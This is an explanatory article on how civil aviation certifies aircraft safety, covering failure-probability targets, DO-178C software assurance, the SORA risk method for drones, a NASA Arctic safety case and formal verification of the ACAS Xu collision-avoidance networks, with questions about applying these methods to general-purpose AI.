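# Safety assurance for autonomous aircraft, and whether it transfers to general-purpose AI

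## How an aircraft is shown to be safe enough to fly

Safety assurance in civil aviation means establishing, before an aircraft enters service, that it is safe enough for its intended job. The manufacturer gathers the evidence, and a public authority judges it. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Certification is the authority's finding that the design meets the rules, and an aircraft may not fly in ordinary service without it. These methods were developed for airliners flown by trained pilots. Engineers now adapt them to drones, software that has learned its task from data, and aircraft that can fly without a pilot. Some researchers have also proposed using them for artificial intelligence unrelated to flying.

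An approval covers a particular design doing a particular job in particular surroundings. The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. It considers a program only as part of a specific function on a specific aircraft. This is because a hazard is a condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and a program that commands a steep descent, for example, does no damage on an office computer.

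A system's operating domain, also called its operational design domain, is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, speed, inputs) in which its maker claims it is safe. The flight manual contains much of an airliner's operating domain, including limits on speed, altitude and weather. Some foreseeable conditions, such as volcanic ash, fall outside the domain. No aircraft with current technology can fly through ash safely, so the FAA does not require equipment to work normally in it, and crews must avoid it.

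### Failure conditions and the probability allowed for each

A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard. The FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how makers of large airliners can meet the system-safety rule. It sorts failure conditions into five grades and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) sets the limits for smaller aircraft. The table compares large airliners with the lightest class, typically single-engine piston aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less.

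| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour, large airliner | Ceiling per flight hour, lightest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
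| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion. The FAA calls an event this unlikely "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the service life of all aircraft of the type. A second condition is that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however reliable the part. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight.

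The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a fairly rough calculation from the 1960s. The British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA still uses this figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation below one in a billion carries little weight if experience shows that the failure can happen.

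The FAA applied the same reasoning to light aircraft with different inputs. Small single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, system failures caused about a tenth of these, and each aircraft had perhaps ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA therefore limited the probability of each condition to one in a million per flight hour. The limit is stricter for larger and more complex aircraft, reaching one in a billion for commuter aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, despite their low weight.

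### Eight steps, and one autopilot function

A probability target does not include a method for meeting it. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the traditional engineering process in eight steps. This section illustrates them with an autopilot's altitude-hold function, which keeps an aircraft level at a chosen height. The design details are invented.

1. The environment model describes everything outside the function that bears on it. For altitude hold this includes how the aircraft responds when its nose moves, turbulence, the sensors that infer height from air pressure, how those sensors fail and how often, and the trained pilots who can switch the autopilot off.

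2. The system requirements set out what the function must achieve, and leave open how. Here the requirement might be to keep the aircraft within 100 feet of the altitude that the pilot selected.

3. In hazard analysis, engineers look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. One is an uncommanded pitch-down, in which the nose drops although no pilot asked for it. Another is a blocked pressure sensor: the reading stays constant while the aircraft sinks, and the autopilot has no error to correct.

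4. The safety requirements turn those hazards into constraints. No single fault may cause a pitch-down from which the pilots cannot recover, and combinations of faults that do so must be extremely improbable. The autopilot must also disconnect, with a loud warning, when two altitude sensors disagree.

5. Requirements validation is the check that these constraints are the right ones and cover all the hazards. It often turns up new hazards. A disconnection in heavy turbulence, for example, hands control to the pilots at the moment when they are busiest. Engineers add that hazard to the list, write a requirement for it and go round again until the list stops growing.

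6. The system specification describes how the function works: say, two computing channels with separate sensors, a comparator that disconnects both when their commands differ, and a limit on how far the autopilot can move the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. Designers who come across a dangerous circumstance at this stage report it to the systems engineers, who reopen the validation.

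7. Engineers then build the function and verify it, which means showing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. They rely mainly on code review, static analysis (automated inspection of a program without running it) and testing. The more serious the possible harm, the more independent the checkers must be of the developers.

8. The safety case, or assurance case in Bloomfield and Rushby's wording, is the overall argument that all this work justifies the claim that altitude hold is safe enough on this aircraft. It supports the decision to put the aircraft into service, and it gives outsiders something definite to challenge.

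Engineers seem to have mastered verification far better than requirements validation. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the techniques are elementary and slow. They trace modern failures to requirements validation, and often to underlying problems in the environment model or the hazard analysis, with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious example. This is the judgement of two experienced practitioners, not a published count of accidents. If they are right, aircraft systems usually fail by doing exactly what their specifications say in situations that their designers did not foresee.

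### The standards

Industry committees write the detailed working methods, and authorities accept them as one way of complying with the rules. Three documents matter most.

SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023) covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems, including the validation of requirements and the verification of the design. EUROCAE, the European standards body, explains in its equivalent document, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), that this discipline is needed because different companies often build interdependent parts of the same aircraft.

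SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023) covers the safety assessment that runs alongside development. The assessment starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list each function and grade the effects of losing it and of its malfunctioning. These effects can differ widely. If altitude hold switches itself off with a clear warning, the pilots fly by hand and the failure condition may be minor, but if it puts the aircraft into a dive close to the ground, the failure condition may be catastrophic. Engineers then use a fault tree to work back from the dive to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and a failure modes and effects analysis to work forward from the failure of each part to its consequences. They also look for common causes, such as a single burst pipe or maintenance error that could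 disable two supposedly separate channels.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a process in which the safety assessment provides the safety requirements and criticality levels, and the system process allocates requirements to individual items of hardware and software. Standards for those items then apply. The standard for software is DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA.

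DO-178C is a standard for development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously people specified, built and checked a system. Its five levels run from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, to E, for software with no safety effect. The level depends on the harm a failure could cause, so a short, simple program can be level A and a huge entertainment system can be level E. It also depends on the class of aircraft. In the FAA's scheme for small aircraft, a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic typically needs level A on a commuter aircraft but only level C in the lightest class.

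Two techniques in DO-178C matter for the later comparison with learned systems. The first, requirements traceability, means that engineers can trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might behave in unexpected ways.

Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then record which parts of the code ran. Code that never ran means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a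 decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, altitude hold might engage only if the pilot has selected it, the sensors agree and nobody is pushing on the control column. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions met, and three that each break a different condition. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of testing to distinguish the measured claim (the tests ran and found no errors) from the useful claim (the program has no unreachable code), and they want a stated theory to connect the two.

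Both techniques assume that a person wrote each part of the program for a reason. Luettig and colleagues state explicitly that the certification process assumes humans designed the system with good intentions.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

Flight testing alone would take far too long to show that an aircraft is safe enough. If a function fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which that probability falls to 5%, which is (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. A thousand failure-free hours support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need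 a thousand years. One failure in that time would leave the claim unsupported, and a change to the software raises the question of whether the earlier hours still count.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates the testing time for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

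They also ruled out two apparent solutions. The first is to find and repair bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to under 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

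The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the voted system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. People who write the same program tend to have trouble with the same parts. A longer experiment could not establish independence at the level required either, because it would take as much testing as the original problem.

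Testing may still be able to show very high reliability if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. A digital flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so this exception doesn't apply to it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim for software in general with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

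### What fills the gap

To show that hardware is safe enough, engineers rely largely on redundancy and analysis. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. A test can support the rate for one channel with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units would accumulate in about four months. Engineers understand the physical causes of hardware failure well enough that separate power supplies, wiring and housings make independence plausible. The FAA treats any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

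This arithmetic does not work for design errors, because every copy of a program contains the same mistake. Confidence in the design has to come from the development process instead. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but considers it impossible or impractical for complex ones and lets the manufacturer use development assurance instead, with rigour in proportion to the possible harm. Following DO-178C exactly does not measure the software's failure rate, and no theorem connects level A with one failure in a billion hours. The case for trusting the method rests largely on the record of aircraft built that way.

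Service history also counts in individual approvals. For small aircraft, the FAA accepts a good record from a similar installation as part or all of the evidence for some requirements, if the applicant can show that the equipment, its function, its design and its environment are similar in both installations. A new kind of system has no such record, so the FAA recommends extra caution in the analysis or the design. Service data may later allow the manufacturer to relax that caution.

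The safety argument for a crewed airliner also relies on its pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and responding to it does not overload the crew, the analysis may treat the response as successful. Much of the aircraft's safety therefore depends on two trained people whose reliability is not included in the calculation, and a designer who removes them has to replace whatever they contributed.

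### Compliance and safety cases

Manufacturers usually show that a crewed airliner is safe enough to fly by complying with prescribed rules. The aviation authority sets these rules before a manufacturer applies, and much of their content comes from long experience with similar aircraft. The manufacturer must then show that its design meets each rule. The FAA's circulars describe acceptable means of compliance, but an applicant may propose others.

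A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It has a top claim, such as "altitude hold is safe on this aircraft within these limits", smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence for each smaller claim. The applicant has to decide what needs to be shown as well as show it. This suits designs that no existing rules cover, but it also lets a persuasive author leave out an awkward hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They propose writing each doubt into the argument as a separate claim, which the author must either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk.

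In practice, standards compliance and safety cases overlap. An airliner's compliance file contains a system safety assessment, which is an argument from evidence to a conclusion, much like a safety case. A safety case may also include compliance with a standard as evidence.

### The question of transfer

The process described above starts from a known function. Altitude hold has one job, a handful of inputs, an output that a simple device can limit and an environment that engineers have studied for decades. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is built to perform many kinds of task in settings that its developer does not fix in advance. The same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question within an hour, for people with no training in its use. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional steps hard to apply.

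Can the methods used to show that an aircraft is safe enough to fly also show that a general-purpose AI system is safe enough to release? If only some of them can, which ones, and what would have to replace the rest?

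## A drone flown beyond its pilot's sight: approving the operation

The FAA grades an airliner's failure conditions largely by how they would affect the people aboard. A drone has nobody aboard, and the harm it can do depends mostly on where it is flying. A motor failure that would only wreck the drone over a ploughed field could kill someone over a market square. Aviation authorities therefore approve many drone flights as operations, meaning a given aircraft flown by a given organisation over a stated area of ground and through a stated block of air. This matters most for flight beyond visual line of sight, where the remote pilot can't see the drone or the aircraft around it.

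Authorities in the European Union, Australia, Canada and elsewhere use a ten-step method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a consortium of national aviation authorities, set out version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes the same ten steps in its guidance to the European drone regulation. SORA applies to a middle category of flights, between low-risk ones that need no such assessment and high-risk ones that need traditional certification. It does not cover drones that carry people.

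JARUS bases its safety targets on the risk that crewed aviation already poses to outsiders. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the operation. In the air, it is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers do this.

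The ground target limits how often a drone may go out of control. If this happens λ times per hour and each loss of control kills d bystanders on average, the product λd must stay below 10⁻⁶. If d were 0.01, for illustration, the drone could go out of control at most once in 10,000 hours. Over ten times as many people, the limit would be once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, demonstrating the 10,000-hour rate takes about 30,000 hours without a loss of control, which 100 drones could fly in 300 hours each. Operators who use SORA place the operation in a risk class that determines what evidence they must produce, so they do not have to make this calculation.

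### Ground risk and air risk

The operator starts by drawing the operation on a map. The flight geography is the space in which the drone normally flies. A contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that strays into this volume must follow set procedures to return. Together they form the operational volume. A ground risk buffer surrounds the operational volume's footprint and is where the drone should come down if the crew loses control.

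The intrinsic ground risk class runs from 1 to 10 and depends on the drone's largest dimension, its maximum speed and the highest population density in the mapped area. For a drone up to 3 metres across with a maximum speed of up to 35 metres per second, the class is 1 over ground that the operator keeps clear of the public and 3 where fewer than five people live per square kilometre. Each tenfold rise in the density limit adds one class, up to 7 for densities below 50,000. Larger or faster drones start in a higher class.

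Mitigations can lower the class. Roofs that would shelter people lower it by one or two points, as do restrictions on where or when the drone flies. Observers who watch the ground during the flight lower it by one. A parachute, or another device that softens the impact, lowers it by one or two, depending on how well the operator can show that it works. Each point represents a risk reduction of about 90%. If the final class is still above 7, the operation falls outside SORA, and the operator may have to seek certification.

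The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. It depends on altitude, whether controllers manage the airspace, and whether the flight is near an airport or over a city. Class a includes parts of Alaska and northern Sweden, where crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding them. The operator may lower the class by flying at quieter times or within tighter limits.

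The drone must still avoid the remaining traffic. In every class, JARUS accepts a pilot keeping the drone in sight as a way to do this. For flights beyond visual line of sight in classes b to d, it calls for a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and avoids them. In class b, below 500 feet, the escape manoeuvre may be little more than a rapid descent to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. For regular flights in class d, JARUS expects authorities to require systems that meet recognised industry standards.

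### From risk class to evidence

The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and represents the level of confidence that the operation will stay under control.

| SAIL | Combinations of final ground risk class and air risk class that lead to it |
|---|---|
| I | Ground 1 or 2 with air a |
| II | Ground 1 or 2 with air b; ground 3 with air a or b |
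| III | Ground 4 with air a or b |
| IV | Ground 5 with air a or b; ground 1 to 5 with air c |
| V | Ground 6 with air a, b or c |
| VI | Ground 7 with any air class; air d with any ground class up to 7 |

The SAIL sets the standard of proof for 17 operational safety objectives. They cover the competence of the operator and the manufacturer, maintenance, crew training, the radio link, procedures, weather limits and the design of the drone. JARUS describes the list as the collected experience of many experts. Each objective has low, medium or high robustness, which depends on how much the safety measure reduces risk and how certain that reduction is. The weaker of the two decides the level, so a measure that greatly reduces risk but has poor evidence counts as low.

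The type of proof depends on the level. At the low level, the operator generally declares that it has met the objective and keeps the evidence in case the authority asks for it. At the medium level, the operator submits the evidence, typically test results or operating data. At the high level, a competent third party, which may be the authority itself, checks that the result is acceptable. The operator gathers everything into what JARUS calls a comprehensive safety portfolio, which is a safety case for the operation.

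### The same drone in two places

Two hypothetical operations use the same drone, which is 3 metres across and has a maximum speed of 30 metres per second. Both take place in Class B airspace, and the operator claims no mitigations for either. The first is over scattered homes and small businesses, with 50 to 500 people per square kilometre. The second is over a dense city, with 5,000 to 50,000 people per square kilometre.

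| | Sparsely populated area | City |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 5 | 7 |
| SAIL | IV | VI |
| Objectives at low robustness | 1 | 0 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 12 | 0 |
| Objectives at high robustness | 4 | 17 |

The aircraft is the same in both columns. Over the scattered homes, the operator can support the crew-training objective with its own evidence, but over the city a third party has to verify that evidence. The largest jump is in the objective that the drone's essential components follow an airworthiness design standard. It goes from low to high, so the operator needs verified evidence instead of a declaration. Much of that evidence has to come from the manufacturer, which may never have produced it.

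Mitigations can lower the requirements again. A parachute with high robustness takes two points off the city's ground risk class and returns the operation to SAIL IV, but the parachute then needs evidence at the high level. Moving to the city may also change the air risk. If the city's airspace is in air risk class c, the SAIL without the parachute stays at VI, but the detect-and-avoid system must meet the medium requirement instead of the low one.

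### Containment

Everything so far assumes that the drone stays within its mapped area. Containment means the technical and operational measures that keep it there and make a flyaway less likely. The adjacent area, which a flyaway would put at risk, extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The example drone could fly 5.4 kilometres in that time. The operator must use the highest population density inside the mapped area, but uses the average for the adjacent area because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

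The containment requirement depends on the difference in risk between the two areas, and it can become less strict as the SAIL rises. Suppose the drone could not break through the roof of an ordinary house, and it flies next to a city with an average of 20,000 people per square kilometre and no crowds of 40,000 or more nearby. At SAIL II, which might apply if the drone flew over almost empty land, the operation needs medium containment. At SAIL III or above, low containment is enough, because the operator has already given stronger evidence that it will keep control of the drone. If a crowd of more than 400,000 gathers within a kilometre, JARUS rules out the operation at SAIL III and below.

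### A safety case for the Arctic

SORA gives operators a ready-made list of objectives. NASA had to build more of the argument itself for MIZOPEX, a project that ended in 2013 and used two types of drone, flown from Oliktok Point, Alaska, to study the edge of the Arctic sea ice. American rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and drone operators normally met this requirement with observers on the ground or in a chase plane. NASA used an air-defence radar instead because of the Arctic conditions, and the FAA required a safety case for the change. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes the case, which the FAA approved.

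The top claim was that drones could cross a corridor of American airspace at an acceptable level of risk with radar in place of observers. The corridor was 1 nautical mile wide and 2,000 feet high, and extended 16 nautical miles north to international airspace. Two sub-claims supported the top claim. The first was that the radar would detect an intruding aircraft early enough for the drone to avoid it. The second was that the team had dealt with the new hazards of relying on radar, including loss of the radar.

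A calculation supported the first sub-claim. A drone halfway along the corridor would have to fly 8 nautical miles to reach either end. At 70 knots, its top speed into a headwind, this would take 411 seconds, and the team added 30 seconds for a turn. In those 441 seconds, an intruder at 250 knots, faster than most aircraft in the area, would cover 30.65 nautical miles. With a margin of 1 nautical mile, the radar needed a range of 31.65 nautical miles.

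The radar's specification gave a range of 40.5 nautical miles, but when the team tested it with a light aircraft, the range was 33, just over a mile more than necessary. The radar therefore covered all the airspace that mattered around the southern end of the corridor, but not all of it around the northern end. It also had a blind cone directly overhead. The shorter range left the operator less time to judge whether an intruder would cross the corridor, so the team limited crossings to periods when the radar had shown clear airspace for some time.

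Denney and colleagues describe several further barriers against a mid-air collision:

- Only one drone could be in the corridor at a time.
- If an intruder appeared, the drone turned back, waited in a holding pattern or hurried out of the corridor, depending on its position.
- The drones carried transponders so that air traffic control could track them, and the crew broadcast their position by radio.
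- Flights took place only in good visibility, which gave other pilots a chance to see the drone.
- Observers checked the radar's blind cone before take-off.
- A drone that lost its control links flew to a preset holding point. Over international waters, a timer eventually sent it home, and the two drones' timers were more than 20 minutes apart.

The hazard analysis had five entries, all with a high initial risk. The team judged that its measures reduced four of these risks to medium, which was acceptable under its scheme. For loss of the radar, the published table lists the remaining risk as "High / Medium", although the scheme classed high risks as unacceptable. In one of the worst cases, the radar would fail while a drone was flying home through the corridor. The drone would continue home while the crew asked air traffic control to track it and warn other aircraft.

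The range calculation is strong evidence because a flight test could have refuted it, and did correct one of its inputs. The estimates of how often intruders would appear are much weaker, because the team had little data on local air traffic and rated likelihood in words rather than numbers. The team also assumed that cargo aircraft capable of 250 knots or more would keep to their usual routes, and it left crew error and the drones' airworthiness to other NASA processes.

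### Goal Structuring Notation

NASA submitted the Arctic case as a report in the FAA's preferred format. Denney and colleagues say that this format is good for collecting evidence but often leaves the reasoning implicit. They suggest adding a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six kinds of box. A goal states a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support it, and a solution points to the evidence. The other three record the context, the assumptions and the justification for a step. In the Arctic case, "the radar detects intruders early enough" would be a goal, the flight test a solution, and the 250-knot limit an assumption that a reviewer could find and question.

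In *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, Clothier, Denney and Pai illustrate the notation with a drone battery. The top goal is that the battery system tolerates failures acceptably. One strategy goes through the system's failure modes. A short-circuit analysis supports the claim that short circuits cannot happen, but the claim about overheating is marked with a small diamond, which means it still needs evidence. A second strategy, also marked with a diamond, relies on redundant batteries and assumes that they fail independently. The diamonds mark gaps that a reader could easily miss in a long report.

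They also apply GSN to a later set of NASA drone trials over a thinly populated part of California's Central Valley. They split the claim that the flights are safe into one claim about mid-air collisions and another about drones hitting the ground. They then split the collision claim by how a collision could begin, either with a drone leaving its approved range or with another aircraft entering it.

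The barriers for each route come from a bow-tie diagram. The event the crew wants to avoid, here the loss of safe separation between a drone and a crewed aircraft, is in the centre. Its causes are on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines between them. If another aircraft enters the range, the barriers include an independent means of aborting the flight. If the drone strays, the crew turns to emergency procedures. Clothier and colleagues then argue for each barrier and each part of it, and check whether one fault could disable several at once. They acknowledge that bow-tie assessments are inherently qualitative. Assessors can add a simple numerical model, but this reduces accuracy.

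Writing such an argument for every flight would take a lot of work. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) proposes a shared template with parameters for the features that vary across small drones and their missions. Software then uses the template to generate the safety case for a particular flight.

### Part 108 and the right of way

In the United States, drone operators have mostly needed individual exemptions to fly beyond visual line of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine low-altitude flights of this kind. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), the drones would have to meet performance standards, identify themselves remotely and be able to detect and avoid other aircraft. Operators would need certification, and the rule would also cover companies that provide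 traffic-management services. A general rule has to account for local population and air traffic through fixed categories of place, rather than through each applicant's description, as SORA does.

The main dispute is about who gives way. Crowell & Moring report that drones under Part 108 would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield to crewed aircraft that were broadcasting their position through the standard ADS-B Out system or an approved alternative. It would also have to yield to aircraft taking off or landing, and to any crewed aircraft in Class B or Class C controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

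The proposal would make the drone's task easier in much of the country, because receiving a broadcast is simpler than using radar or cameras to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The Arctic radar was there mainly to find such aircraft, many of which would have to give way to the drone under the proposal. But pilots can yield only to drones they have noticed, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. Many commenters also objected that right-of-way rules that vary from place to place would cause confusion.

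The first comment period drew about 3,100 submissions, according to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*. More than half concerned the right of way, AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports. The FAA took further comments for two weeks in early 2026, partly to learn whether portable devices could make more crewed aircraft detectable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. The statutory deadline was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

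### Counting people and enforcing a boundary

SORA covers only deaths among people outside the operation, partly because governments record nearly all of them. It leaves out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and harm that builds up over time. JARUS says infrastructure needs a separate assessment because countries differ in how they view such damage.

Even the number of people below the drone is harder to establish than the tables suggest. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that the drone operator FlyingBasket found that more detailed maps can artificially raise the density figure, and with it the SAIL. Suppose 40 people live in one apartment building and nobody else lives in the surrounding square kilometre. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the density is 40 people per square kilometre. On a map with 200-metre squares, the square containing the building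 has a density of 1,000 people per square kilometre. For the 3-metre drone in class b airspace, this raises the ground risk class from 4 to 6 and the SAIL from III to V.

The link between the SAIL and the target of one death per million hours also remains partly an assumption. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* tells assessors to assume that an application using the British version of SORA meets the target. The CAA is working with JARUS to supply newer accident data and check the assumptions behind the figures.

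The other requirement is a boundary the operator can draw and enforce. A drone has a known maximum speed, so engineers can calculate how far it could get in three minutes and count the people within that distance. Nobody can do this for an AI agent that escapes onto a network. The crew can also end the flight when the drone reaches the edge. Applicants can still manipulate the map to some extent, for example by adding land they never intend to fly over so that different areas count as adjacent. JARUS tells authorities to look for this and prevent it.

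## A neural network for collision avoidance: what formal proof achieved

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of successors to the TCAS equipment that large airliners must carry. Once a second, it compares the drone's course with that of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises a turn if the two may come too close. Its decision rules fill a very large table. Researchers trained small neural networks to replace the table, and others then tried to prove mathematically that the networks were safe.

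### The score table

The designers of ACAS Xu model an encounter as a Markov decision process. The states describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving, and the actions are the advisories. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step has a reward or penalty, and the designers penalize both near-collisions and unnecessary alerts.

The score of taking action a in state s is

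Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The score is therefore the immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. A computer calculates all the scores before any flight, using a method called dynamic programming. In the air, the system only looks up the current state and chooses the advisory with the best score.

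Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

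The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (a turn at 3 degrees per second).

Dividing each input into steps gives 120 million states. The table stores five scores for each state, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced the table by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues wanted something under 120 megabytes that could run on older avionics, because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

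### Forty-five small networks

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones, here the table's scores. The first network needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long to produce an answer.

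Julian and colleagues solved the speed problem by training 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one network runs at a time, taking the other five inputs and producing five scores. Each network in their published version has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 adjustable numbers. The prototype that other researchers later verified has 50 units per layer, or 300 per network, and all 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

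Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because the best two advisories often have similar scores. Training therefore penalised errors more heavily if they tended to reverse the order. Even so, the first set of 45 networks did worse than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 18.5 per 100,000 with the networks and 14.7 with the table. The researchers traced part of the problem to a sudden jump in the table's scores, which a smooth function reproduces poorly. They moved that jump into ordinary code and adjusted the training, and the networks' rate fell to 14.5. The final networks still reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table.

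*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) derives its requirements from RTCA's DO-386, the 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu, and treats the score table as the specification a network must reproduce. This suggests that the networks are still a research proposal and have not replaced the table in the standard.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Simulation tests individual encounters, but a network also accepts all the inputs between them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check all of these inputs at once. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet, and the Reluplex program searches the region for a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. If the program shows that none exists, the condition holds throughout the region.

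The difficulty comes from the units. Each is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on the sum it receives if that sum is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it is either on or off. Fixing the state of every unit would reduce the network to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard technique called the simplex method can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

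Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by temporarily allowing a unit's output to differ from the value its input implies. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, x, and two hidden units, which receive x and −x. The network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5.

1. The program starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
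2. To keep the sum correct, it sets the first unit's output to 0.5. But that unit's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule.
3. The program raises the unit's input to 0.5, which means that x must also be 0.5.
4. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. Every constraint holds, so the answer is yes.

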